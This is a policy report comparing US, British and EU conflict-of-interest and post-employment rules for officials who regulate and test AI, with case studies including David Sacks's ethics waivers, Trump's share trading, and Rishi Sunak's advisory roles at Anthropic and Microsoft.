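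Researchers could adapt the method used to detect favouritism among credit analysts. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models as the American centre, so they could check whether American testers who later joined a developer had rated its models more favourably than British testers did. There are still too few models and job moves for reliable statistics, and the American centre now publishes less of its work.

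The patent office evidence shows that officials can favour likely employers without any explicit agreement, even when they are good at their jobs. That finding is more useful for understanding AI testers than the figure of 12.6 to 17.6 percent, which it would be a mistake to apply to them. Such favouritism would matter much more if Congress let the government block dangerous models, because the right to release a model can be worth far more to a company than a patent.

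## What do US conflict-of-interest rules require, and where do they stop?

It is a crime for US executive branch officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial stake. The ban covers individual decisions and narrowly focused policies, but not broad policies. It has exceptions for small holdings and for officials with a waiver, and it does not apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress.

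### Whose interests count

The main rule, section 208 of the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, forbids officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter when they know they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the rule also applies to advisers who don't sign anything.

Officials must also count the interests of their spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation they serve as a director, trustee or employee, and of anyone they are negotiating with about a job. The interests of adult children, parents and friends do not count. Hoping for a job does not count either, so a patent examiner who favours a firm because he would like to work there does not break section 208 unless he and the firm have started negotiating or have an arrangement.

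Section 208 covers only financial conflicts of interest. An official who secretly wanted to help a foreign government or a political movement would have no conflict under it unless money was also involved, although other laws might apply.

The decision must also affect the official's stake. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) requires a "direct and predictable effect". It gives the example of an environmental engineer who used to work for a large waste company and will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from it. He may check whether the company obeys the law, because his findings are unlikely to stop the pension. If he owned a large block of the company's shares, he could not take part in the check.

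### Why broad policy falls outside the rule

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class" of them. The regulation distinguishes matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, a lawsuit or an investigation, from matters that apply generally to a narrow group, such as a rule for meat-packing companies. A safety rule for every employer in the country is not a particular matter, because it affects too many different people.

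The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk clearly involved a specific party. A testing rule for frontier developers would probably be a particular matter of general applicability, since there are only a few such companies. A presidential speech urging all Americans to use more AI would be neither.

Conflict-of-interest rules can cover a narrow part of a policy even when the policy as a whole is too broad to be covered. In the regulation's example, a bill to reform all of health care is too broad, but writing regulations for a section that limits drug prices is covered because it focuses on drug companies. By the same reasoning, an official with AI shares could discuss the general aims of a national AI strategy but might have to stay out of discussions about export licences for AI chips.

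Leaving out broad policy makes sense because almost everyone has savings, a job or a house whose value depends on the economy. If every such interest counted, hardly anyone could work on economic policy. But the exclusion also leaves a large gap for someone who owns small stakes in hundreds of AI companies. That person could gain more from a policy that helps the whole economy adopt AI than from any single contract.

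### An official with $20,000 in one AI company

The regulation lets officials ignore some small holdings, and the limit depends on the kind of matter. Suppose an official's only relevant investment is $20,000 of shares in an AI company listed on a stock exchange.

| Matter | Most the official may own | With $20,000 in the company |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the company | $15,000 in all the parties together | Barred |
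| A contract with a competitor that would cost the company business | $25,000 in all affected companies together | Free to act |
| A rule for the whole AI industry | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies | Free to act |

The official could therefore help write a rule that raised the value of the shares, but could not help decide whether the company won a contract to supply office software. The limits are stricter for contracts because one official's decision can directly benefit one company.

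The totals include shares that belong to a spouse or minor child. If the official's husband owned another $6,000 in the same company, the total would be $26,000, and the official would have to stay out of all three matters. A rising share price can also push the total over a limit. Once the official knows this has happened, he or she must stop work on the matter, sell enough shares to get back under the limit, or obtain a waiver.

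These exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, so an official with even $1,000 in a private AI start-up gets no exemption. The exemption for diversified investment funds has no dollar limit, so an official with $100,000 in funds that hold AI shares may act on matters that affect those companies. For funds that concentrate on one industry, the limit is $50,000.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the ethics rules for the executive branch, raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002).

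### Selling, stepping aside or getting permission

An official whose holdings exceed the limits has three lawful options, the simplest of which is recusal. The official should tell whoever assigned the work but usually does not have to put anything in writing, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether a recusal took place.

Officials can also end the conflict by selling the investment, which is called divestment. If the government directs them to sell, they may be able to postpone the tax on their gains by getting a certificate before the sale. Divestment is easier to check than recusal if the official publishes what was sold and when.

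The third option is a waiver. For most officials, the person who appointed them must decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of their work. Officials must first disclose the interest in full and may not act until they receive the waiver. The appointer can consider the value of the investment, its share of the official's total wealth, and how much discretion the official has. The official's good character is not a valid reason to grant a waiver.

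The government can grant a waiver to part-time members of federal advisory committees under a different test, if its need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A member whose stake is too large to pass the ordinary test could still qualify because of rare expertise.

Whoever grants either kind of waiver must consult OGE "when practicable" and send it a copy, but OGE cannot veto the waiver. The president has delegated the decision for many White House staff, and for members of presidential committees, to the White House counsel, his own chief lawyer. The public can ask to see a waiver, although the government may remove some information first.

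### Past employers and future ones

Section 208 does not cover an official's friendships or old jobs that no longer pay them. A separate impartiality rule applies when a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's fairness. It normally covers a former employer for one year after the official leaves, but only in matters to which that employer is a party. Someone who had left Anthropic six months earlier would probably need permission from their agency to test a Claude model for the government, but could help write testing rules for all developers. Breaking the rule can lead to discipline but is not a crime.

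After officials leave, section 207 limits what they can say to the government on someone else's behalf:

- They may never represent another party to the government on a particular matter involving specific parties that they personally worked on.
- For two years, they may not do so on such a matter if it was under their official responsibility near the end of their service.
- Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any subject for a year, and the most senior may not do so for two years.
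- For a year, senior officials may not represent or advise a foreign government or political party that wants to influence the US government.

None of these limits stops a government tester from taking a job at an AI developer the day after leaving government. The tester could never argue the company's side before the government over an evaluation he or she had worked on, but could usually advise colleagues who were arguing it. The law therefore restricts the use of old contacts much more than it restricts trading leniency for a job, which the patent studies suggest can happen.

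### Disclosure and enforcement

Senior officials must publish reports of their investments, with values in broad ranges such as $1 million to $5 million. Many less senior employees and most part-time officials file reports that only the government sees. In July 2026, the Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) let career posts keep their existing reporting status when the government moves them into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The move therefore does not require staff to publish holdings that were previously confidential.

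OGE advises and trains officials and reviews disclosures, but cannot prosecute. Ethics officers in each agency handle everyday questions, inspectors general can investigate, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring a case. Breaking section 208 carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC's database of federal court cases lists two in fiscal year 2026 on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. This could be because officials mostly obey the law, because waivers and recusals resolve most conflicts before they become crimes, or because offenders aren't caught.

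Enforcement is weakest near the top of government. The president chooses the attorney general, can pardon offenders, and dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics in February 2025. According to a 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, no president had previously dismissed a Senate-confirmed head of the office.

### Lighter rules for part-time officials

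A special government employee is someone the government appoints to serve for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. Section 208 applies to these officials too, but other rules are looser. For example, they may take a private salary for their government work, which regular officials may not. These looser rules let the government consult a surgeon or an engineer who would not give up a career to advise it for a few weeks.

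A further exemption lets special government employees on advisory committees work on a matter of general applicability that affects their employer, as long as it affects similar companies in the same way. The regulation's example is a chemist at a drug company who helps write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials while the company develops its own vaccine. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer. An engineer who works for a missile company could help plan the next generation of missiles, but one who also owned $20,000 of the company's stock would need another exemption or a waiver.

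This arrangement works better for an expert who has one employer and a narrow question to answer than for an adviser who has many investments and a say in policy for a whole industry. David Sacks, for example, had hundreds of investments when he advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency.

### David Sacks's waivers

President-elect Trump announced Sacks's appointment in December 2024. Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, and wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* noted that the post did not require him to sell his investments or disclose them publicly, but that section 208 still applied. He therefore needed to sell the investments, recuse himself or get a waiver.

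Sacks sold many of his holdings and received waivers for much of the rest. The first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, concerned cryptocurrency. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own. He kept stakes in private crypto companies that made up less than 3.8 percent of his total investments, and the White House concluded that they were too small to affect his work. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability". It could therefore allow him to help with a law for the whole crypto industry, but not to decide a case against a company he had a stake in.

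The regulation allows the White House to compare an investment with an official's total wealth, but this favours the rich. For an official with $1 billion in total investments, 3.8 percent is $38 million. An official of ordinary means would exceed the automatic exemption for an industry-wide rule by holding $51,000 in affected investments. $38 million is a great deal of money, even if it arguably matters less to a billionaire than $51,000 does to someone with modest savings. The public also could not judge the comparison, because Sacks's total wealth was not disclosed.

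The White House granted a second waiver, for AI, the same month and posted it online in June. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was by then selling his stakes in some of the largest AI companies, including xAI and Meta. The waiver labelled 11 of the AI-related investments he kept as "A.I. Interests" and classified hundreds of others as software or hardware companies. White House lawyers wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but that many probably would at some point.

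### Over 99 percent sold, and 449 left

The White House said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that could raise a conflict of interest. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, November 2025) counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

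These figures can both be correct. For example, an investor with $99.5 million in three large AI companies and $500,000 spread over 449 small ones could sell the three large stakes, removing 99.5 percent of their AI holdings by value, and still have stakes in 449 companies. The figures also depend on which companies count as conflicts. The 99 percent figure covers only companies that the White House thought could raise a concern, and the White House had classified most of the 449 as ordinary software or hardware businesses.

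Some of those classifications are hard to defend. Forty-one of the companies had AI in their names, and the waiver listed Palantir, which advertises AI-powered automation, as a software service. But the newspaper's count is generous too, because it includes companies that merely offer some AI features and that an AI policy might barely affect. Sacks's public filings did not give the value of the stakes, which would be the most useful number. They also omitted when he sold his other assets, so outsiders could not tell whether he had gained from his government work before selling.

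Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR interview published by Michigan Public as *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous and objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. That comparison applies to every valid waiver, since each one makes legal what would otherwise be a crime. The waivers' breadth doesn't make them unlawful, because the regulation allows a waiver to cover all of an official's duties. Her criticism of the analysis is more serious, because the law requires a real judgement about whether the money is likely to affect the official's work.

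Sacks replied that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. Haider (2026), in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*, provides some evidence for this, reporting that he had sold his stakes in xAI and the chip company Groq and missed large gains. The missed gains support his claim that he did not take the job to get rich, but they do not show what he stood to gain from the companies he kept.

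Sacks also said that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. His spokeswoman said more narrowly that OGE had determined which types of AI company he should sell. The crypto waiver states only that the White House consulted OGE and that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. OGE may have agreed, but the waiver does not depend on its agreement.

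Fortune (2025) reported that technology executives including Sam Altman and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly defended Sacks. They know his work, but their companies also benefit from the policies he supported. The campaign group Public Citizen called for his resignation in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, told NPR that he was more worried about Sacks's judgement than his investments.

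### Did his policies affect his investments?

Two of the decisions that the New York Times examined show how much the reach of section 208 depends on the words "direct and predictable". In May 2025 Sacks helped negotiate a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought that Nvidia could earn as much as $200 billion from such sales. Sacks's spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited. The newspaper suggested that spreading Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help his other investments. That may be true, but a gain that reaches a start-up through the growth of a whole industry is probably too indirect for section 208 to cover.

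The link was closer for the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to keep a constant price. Sacks promoted the bill while Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which provides services to stablecoin issuers. That stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. After the law passed, BitGo announced that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Sacks's spokeswoman replied that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.

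Her reply does not settle the legal question, because section 208 also covers laws that affect a narrow group of companies in the same way. If the bill had a direct and predictable effect on BitGo, Sacks needed a waiver to work on it. He had one for crypto policy, but whether the White House should have granted it remains open, and the ethics rules give nobody outside the White House a clear way to overturn that decision.

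### The argument over 130 days

In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether Sacks had worked too many days to remain a special government employee. They calculated in their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2025) that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he did government work.

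OGE counts any day on which an unpaid adviser does more than trivial government work, even from home, so sending a few substantial emails from California could use up a day. The letter was dated on the administration's 167th business day. If Sacks had worked on half of the business days up to then, he would have used about 84 of his 130 days.

His plan left almost no margin over a full year, because half of the year's 260 or so weekdays is about 130 days. A few working weekends, or a few calls on days meant for investing, would have put him over the limit. The White House has not published a list of the days he worked, so the dispute remains unresolved.

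Sacks's status depended largely on how many days the White House expected him to work, so going over the 130-day limit would not automatically have made him a regular employee. But if officials had never expected him to stay under the limit, the stricter rules should have applied to him from the start, including the ban on private pay for government work.

### The president's science council

Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March 2026 and continued as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gives the president outside advice. Warren had already addressed him as the council's chair in March 2025.

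The council is an advisory committee, so the White House can grant its members waivers under the more flexible test, which weighs the need for their advice against the conflict. The exemption for an adviser's employer would not cover Sacks's own stakes in start-ups, so he would still need to recuse himself from any particular matter that affected them or have a waiver that covered it.

Sacks had already left his post as adviser when Trump rejected a draft of the executive order on AI testing on 21 May, hours before the planned signing. Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports his view that the shorter review period in the signed order lets developers take part without delaying new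 models. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

An order about testing frontier models is probably a particular matter, because it focuses on a few developers. Sacks had sold his stake in xAI, so he may have had no interest that barred him from discussing it. It is also unclear whether he was advising Trump as the council's co-chair or as a friend. Section 208 covers only people acting as government officials, so it does not stop a private citizen who owns AI companies from talking to the president about AI policy.

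Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that the president and chief operating officer of Sacks' firm, Craft, are two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns for lighter AI regulation. Section 208 would stop Sacks from agreeing with them in an official meeting only if one of the financial interests it covers was also at stake.

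### The president and his family

Neither section 208 nor the waiver process applies to Trump. Congress excluded the president and vice president from the law's definition of covered officials, partly because nobody else can carry out some of the president's constitutional duties if he recuses himself. It also excluded its own members, who must disclose their share trades but may vote on laws that affect companies they own shares in.

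Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, said in a PBS programme that a defence secretary who owned shares in defence contractors would commit a felony by taking part in decisions that affected them, but a president would not. According to the programme, every president since Ronald Reagan had nevertheless sold his shares or put his assets in a blind trust, in which independent managers do not tell the owner what they buy. Trump's assets are in a trust that is not blind.

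The Washington Post reported in September 2026 that the Trump family's businesses had become increasingly involved in the AI boom while Trump resisted calls to slow AI development. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Post's finding that he had continued to buy and sell shares in office. The Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) summarised other parts of the Post's report, including trades in the chip companies Broadcom and Micron and a $1.2 billion data-centre fund at the investment firm of his eldest son, Donald Trump Jr. The White House denied that there was a conflict.

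A Trump financial disclosure released in May listed 3,642 trades worth at least $220 million in the first three months of 2026, or about 60 per trading day, according to Fortune (2026). NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations’ Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) found that he bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia shares on 10 February and that many of his trades coincided with favourable government decisions. CREW, an ethics watchdog that often criticises him, reports in *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* that he holds millions more in companies that own, run or supply data centres.

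Someone who buys and sells shares in hundreds of companies every month will sometimes buy just before good news by chance, so the timing of one trade among thousands proves little. To show that Trump traded on what he knew as president, investigators would need evidence of who chose the trades and why, or a pattern of well-timed trades too consistent to be luck.

Trump's defenders describe the arrangement in different ways. His son Eric wrote that large financial institutions use a blind trust to invest the family's assets in broad market indexes, and that no family member chooses individual shares. The White House said that the assets were "held in a trust managed by his children", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock One Week Before His Own Government Approved*. A trust that his children manage is not independent in the usual sense. NOTUS's *What Donald Trump Knows About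 His Stock Investments* (2026) points out that Trump signed the disclosure that lists his trades. He can therefore know which companies he owns when he makes decisions about them, even if outside managers pick every share.

The investments of President Trump's sons raise a different problem, because a Pentagon official who awards a contract may know that a son of the president will benefit, even if nobody in the White House mentions it. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) describes contracts for companies that the sons have backed. Democracy Defenders Fund's *The Family Legacy* (2026), a critical report, lists Anduril, which makes AI-guided weapons, among the investments of Donald Trump Jr.'s firm, 1789 Capital. The contracts could still have gone to the best bidders.

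Section 208 would not cover the sons' stakes even if it applied to presidents, because both sons are adults. For the same reason, it does not cover AI investments held by a cabinet secretary's adult child. The impartiality rule can apply to a close relative's interests, but the secretary's department can allow the secretary to work on the matter anyway.

Congress has been considering a ban on share trading by elected officials. Trump has supported a ban for members of Congress but has not called for one for presidents. Senator Warren wants the ban to include the president and vice president. Her August letter to Trump (Senator Warren's office, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he made 21,000 trades in 2025. A ban that included the president would apply to such trades, but his sons could still invest in AI and defence start-ups unless it also covered adult children and private companies.

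## What do British and European Union rules require?

Britain and the European Union control conflicts of interest mostly through declarations, advice and permission, whereas the United States relies on criminal law. A British minister who makes a decision that benefits a company she owns shares in may have to resign, and a European Commission official who does the same may be dismissed, but neither system has a general equivalent of section 208. Bribery is a crime in Britain and throughout the EU, so an official who agreed to approve a model in exchange for a job could still go to prison.

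### British ministers

The Ministerial Code, which the prime minister issues, tells ministers to avoid both real conflicts of interest and ones that people could reasonably perceive. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), Sir Laurie Magnus, writes in his annual report that ministers must declare their shares, property, past jobs and relevant acquaintances within 14 days of taking a post, and any relevant interests of their partner and close family. The department's top civil servant reviews the declaration, and then Magnus does. They may advise the minister to sell an investment, hand it to managers who make all the decisions without telling the owner, or stay out of certain matters.

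These declarations are confidential. Magnus publishes a quarterly list of the interests he considers relevant to each minister's work, although only three editions appeared in the year to March 2026. Parliament's registers show larger shareholdings. Magnus thinks selling investments or giving up control of them is particularly appropriate in departments with wide economic influence, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI.

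Unlike section 208, the code applies to the head of the government. Even a recusal that everyone accepts can fail, though, if the minister's office does not keep track of it. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, agreed in autumn 2024 to stay out of a bill on football governance. He was still asked to confirm that he was content with the proposed chair of the football regulator, and in November 2025 he wrote to Magnus to express regret about his involvement.

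Magnus can open an investigation without the prime minister's consent, but the prime minister decides whether a minister stays. The prime minister can ignore Magnus's advice, though Magnus can require its publication. The process can be quick. Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, referred herself to Magnus over her property and tax affairs on 3 September 2025 and resigned two days later, after he had given his advice.

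### Hogarth, Clifford and other outside advisers

Civil servants and outside advisers declare their interests to the department they work for. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises the government on standards, wants to replace the departments' separate forms and make officials' interests easier for the public to find.

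Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce in June 2023. He had invested in dozens of start-ups, including Anthropic according to press reports, and the taskforce's job was to examine models from companies like Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) or safety tools for them. This addressed the most direct conflict of interest, but companies that only use such models can also gain or lose from AI policy. The White House made a similar distinction when it let David Sacks keep hundreds of stakes in software companies, though Sacks had a say in a much wider range of policy than Hogarth.

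Matt Clifford's position is harder to assess because he advised on AI policy as a whole. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan that Starmer's government adopted in January 2025. He then advised Starmer on AI until summer 2025. The plan called for more computing power and wider government use of AI, which could help the kind of company Entrepreneur First backs. Nobody has shown that he wrote any part of it to benefit an investment.

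Much of the plan would probably be too broad to count as a particular matter under American law. British rules have no such threshold, so a department can also ask an adviser to stay out of a broad policy. But the department has a lot of discretion over what to ask for, and Magnus's quarterly list covers only ministers.

### Jobs after office

Britain's Business Appointment Rules date from 1975. They are meant to stop people from rewarding past favours with jobs, and to stop former ministers and officials from exploiting confidential information or contacts.

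| Who is leaving | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need an application | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Two years | All | Magnus advises |
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | All | The prime minister usually decides, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Those linked to their official work, or that involve lobbying | Their department |
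| More junior civil servants | Usually one year | The same | Their department |

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require permanent secretaries, who head departments, to wait at least three months before taking an outside job, and the wait can be as long as two years. Officials in the top two rows normally may not lobby the government for their new employer for two years. The rules cover civil servants on fixed-term contracts and special advisers, the political staff whom ministers appoint. An outside expert who is neither may have to follow only the terms of their appointment.

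Suppose a junior researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute tests a Claude model, and Anthropic offers her a job six months later. She has had official dealings with the company and may have seen its competitors' confidential information, so she must apply for permission before accepting. Her department could make her wait or keep her away from certain work. One stated aim of the rules is to prevent the hope of a job from influencing officials, a problem researchers found among American patent examiners. But the department would assess her next job without judging whether she had been lenient in her tests. It has to publish summaries only for directors and deputy directors, so the public might never hear about her case.

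### What replaced the old committee

Until 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials on taking jobs after leaving government. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) quotes ACOBA's former chair Eric Pickles calling it "dead in the water, next to useless". The government closed it and gave the work on former ministers to Sir Laurie Magnus, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, took over the work on senior officials and will audit departments' decisions about everyone else.

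By the end of March 2026, Magnus had considered 61 applications. He gave provisional advice within 20 working days on 98 percent of those he received after ACOBA closed. The new system is therefore fast, but these figures do not measure how strict it is.

The main new sanction is financial. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister who announced the change to Parliament, said the prime minister may ask former ministers to repay their severance if they seriously breach the rules. Severance is three months of ministerial salary, according to McFadden (2025). For a cabinet minister that is about £17,000, which someone with a well-paid job at an AI company could easily afford to repay. Magnus can also publish a letter criticising the person.

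Neither measure has satisfied the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which opened the day ACOBA closed and cannot investigate individual cases itself. In July 2026 it recommended that the government explore further penalties, including for employers, and publish a register of serious breaches. Allott reports that the commission received evidence that the rules would be unenforceable without criminal sanctions. Penalties for employers could be more effective than making people repay severance, since the company benefits from the hire and may want government contracts. But the commission warned that harsher rules could discourage talented people from joining the civil service. AI testers might be among them, because many expect to return to industry.

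The rules could still change. The Civil Service Commission opened a public consultation on them in June (Markson 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*). In October, Doug Chalmers, chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, wrote in its article *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum for reform had slowed.

### Rishi Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

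Rishi Sunak, who left office as prime minister in July 2024, applied in 2025 to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. ACOBA handled both applications shortly before it closed. It did not object to either job but said its advice was not an endorsement.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) considers whether Sunak's job at Anthropic could be a reward for something he had done in office. He had launched the government's AI Safety Institute, but the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. He had met the company once, at a roundtable with other businesses. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It was more concerned that Anthropic might gain unfair access to the government through him during intense lobbying over AI regulation.

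The links to Microsoft were closer. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that job notes that Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain, and that a 2024 agreement with the company covered about £9 billion of public spending over five years. But his government had passed a law giving the competition authority new powers over large technology companies, which could hurt Microsoft.

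ACOBA set the same five conditions for both jobs:

- Sunak may not use or disclose privileged information from his time in office.
- He could not lobby the British government for the company or use his official contacts to help it.
- He could not advise it on bids or contracts relating directly to the government's work.
- He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.
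- He could not initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

The first condition has no end date. The other four ran for two years from the day he left office, so they expired in July 2026, about nine months after ACOBA's advice. The Cabinet Office had also suggested barring him from advising clients or investors he had significant dealings with as prime minister, but ACOBA did not make this a separate condition.

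Sunak told ACOBA that he would give his pay from both jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. This reduces any concern that he is profiting from his old office, but does not affect what the companies might gain from his contacts. Both companies agreed in writing to keep his role within the conditions. While he is a member of Parliament, he must also obey Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

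### George Osborne at OpenAI

OpenAI hired George Osborne in December 2025 to lead OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on AI projects. Osborne was chancellor, Britain's finance minister, until July 2016. The two-year rules stopped applying to him in 2018, so he did not need advice and faced no conditions.

Britain's lobbying register doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only consultants who lobby for clients. Chalmers says they do 4 to 6 percent of lobbying. A company's own executives can lobby without registering. The rules therefore placed five conditions on Sunak, whose jobs were supposed to involve no contact with the British government, and none on Osborne, whose job is to deal with governments. Osborne's knowledge from his time in government is much older than Sunak's, which justifies some of the difference, but useful contacts can last longer than two years.

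### European Union officials and experts

The Staff Regulations, the law that governs the EU's civil servants, forbid officials from handling a matter in which a personal interest, including a family or financial one, could impair their independence. An official who gets such a matter must report it at once, and the institution can assign it to someone else. Officials also may not hold a stake in a company that their institution regulates or deals with if the stake is large enough to impair their independence. The law sets no monetary limit, so a Commission official with $20,000 of shares in an AI company could not look up whether that stake is too large, as an American official could.

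Former EU officials must tell their institution about any new work they plan in the two years after they leave. If the work relates to their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the work counts as approved. Senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for during the first year after they leave. Penalties range from a warning to dismissal, and the institution can withhold part of a retired official's pension.

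European commissioners, the politicians who lead the Commission, have a separate code. It bans them from lobbying the Commission on matters in their former portfolio for two years after they leave office, or three years for the Commission's president. The EU's Court of Justice can take away a commissioner's pension for a serious breach of duty.

The AI Act sets stricter rules for its scientific panel, which advises the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous general-purpose models. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests. American law, by contrast, lets some members of advisory committees help write a rule that affects their own employer.

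The Commission also chose independent experts from outside to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the act. It required these experts, who chaired the working groups, to have no interests that could affect their impartiality. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including the companies that would decide whether to sign the code.

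Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the companies had better access to the chairs than other participants did. The chairs needed technical information from the companies, so some special access was reasonable. But even a chair with no financial interest can give too much weight to whoever provides the most detailed advice.

### Cédric O and Mistral

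EU staff rules do not cover national ministers, so French authorities were responsible for judging Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. For three years after leaving office, French ministers must ask the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life before taking private work. It can forbid the work or set conditions. Taking a job with a company they supervised in office can also be a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison.

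The authority allowed O to open a consultancy as long as he did not lobby former government colleagues. In 2023 he became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a new French AI developer. French media reported that he had paid about €176 for shares that were worth around €23 million by the end of the year. He also campaigned publicly against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, which France's government was trying to weaken.

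Critics thought O, a former minister, was using his influence to help his own investment. O said that he had respected the authority's conditions, and the authority is not publicly known to have found a breach. Its favourable decision on the consultancy covered only whether he could do the work under those conditions, not whether his later campaign was proper.

The government had also appointed O to its committee on generative AI in September 2023, so he could advise it without approaching anyone. It is unclear whether he changed the government's position. France had an obvious interest in protecting a promising national company, and Germany and Italy supported similar changes to the act.

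### How the three systems compare

| | United States | Britain | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main penalties | Criminal: fines or prison | Administrative and political: loss of office, public criticism, a request to repay severance | Administrative: discipline, dismissal, reduced pension |
| Advance approval of a new job | Usually none | Needed by ministers and top officials; by others if the job is linked to their work | Officials must give notice, and the institution can forbid the job |
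| Length of restrictions | One or two years for most; permanent for specific cases an official worked on | Usually one or two years; no limit for privileged information | Two years of notice; usually a one-year lobbying ban for senior officials |
| Public disclosure | Senior officials' investments, in broad ranges of value; waivers on request | Ministers' relevant interests; advice on senior people's new jobs | Commissioners' and panel members' interests; a yearly list of senior officials' cases |

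American penalties are the harshest, but courts rarely impose them. In Britain or at the European Commission, a tester who wants to join a developer might have to wait for a decision, which gives someone a chance to object before she starts.

Requiring advance approval is useful only if the institution giving it is willing to refuse. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, urged the Commission to temporarily forbid former officials from taking risky jobs when it could not enforce conditions on those jobs. Conditions are especially hard to enforce inside a private company, because the former official's new colleagues may be the only people who know what advice she gives.

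## How can a public AI body stay independent and still hire experts?

A public body can hire people from AI companies and stay reasonably independent if it makes them sell their shares, limits what any of them can decide alone, and lets outsiders check their work. Banning such hires would be simpler but would exclude most of the people who can tell when a developer is wrong about its own model, because they learned how by working for a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI.

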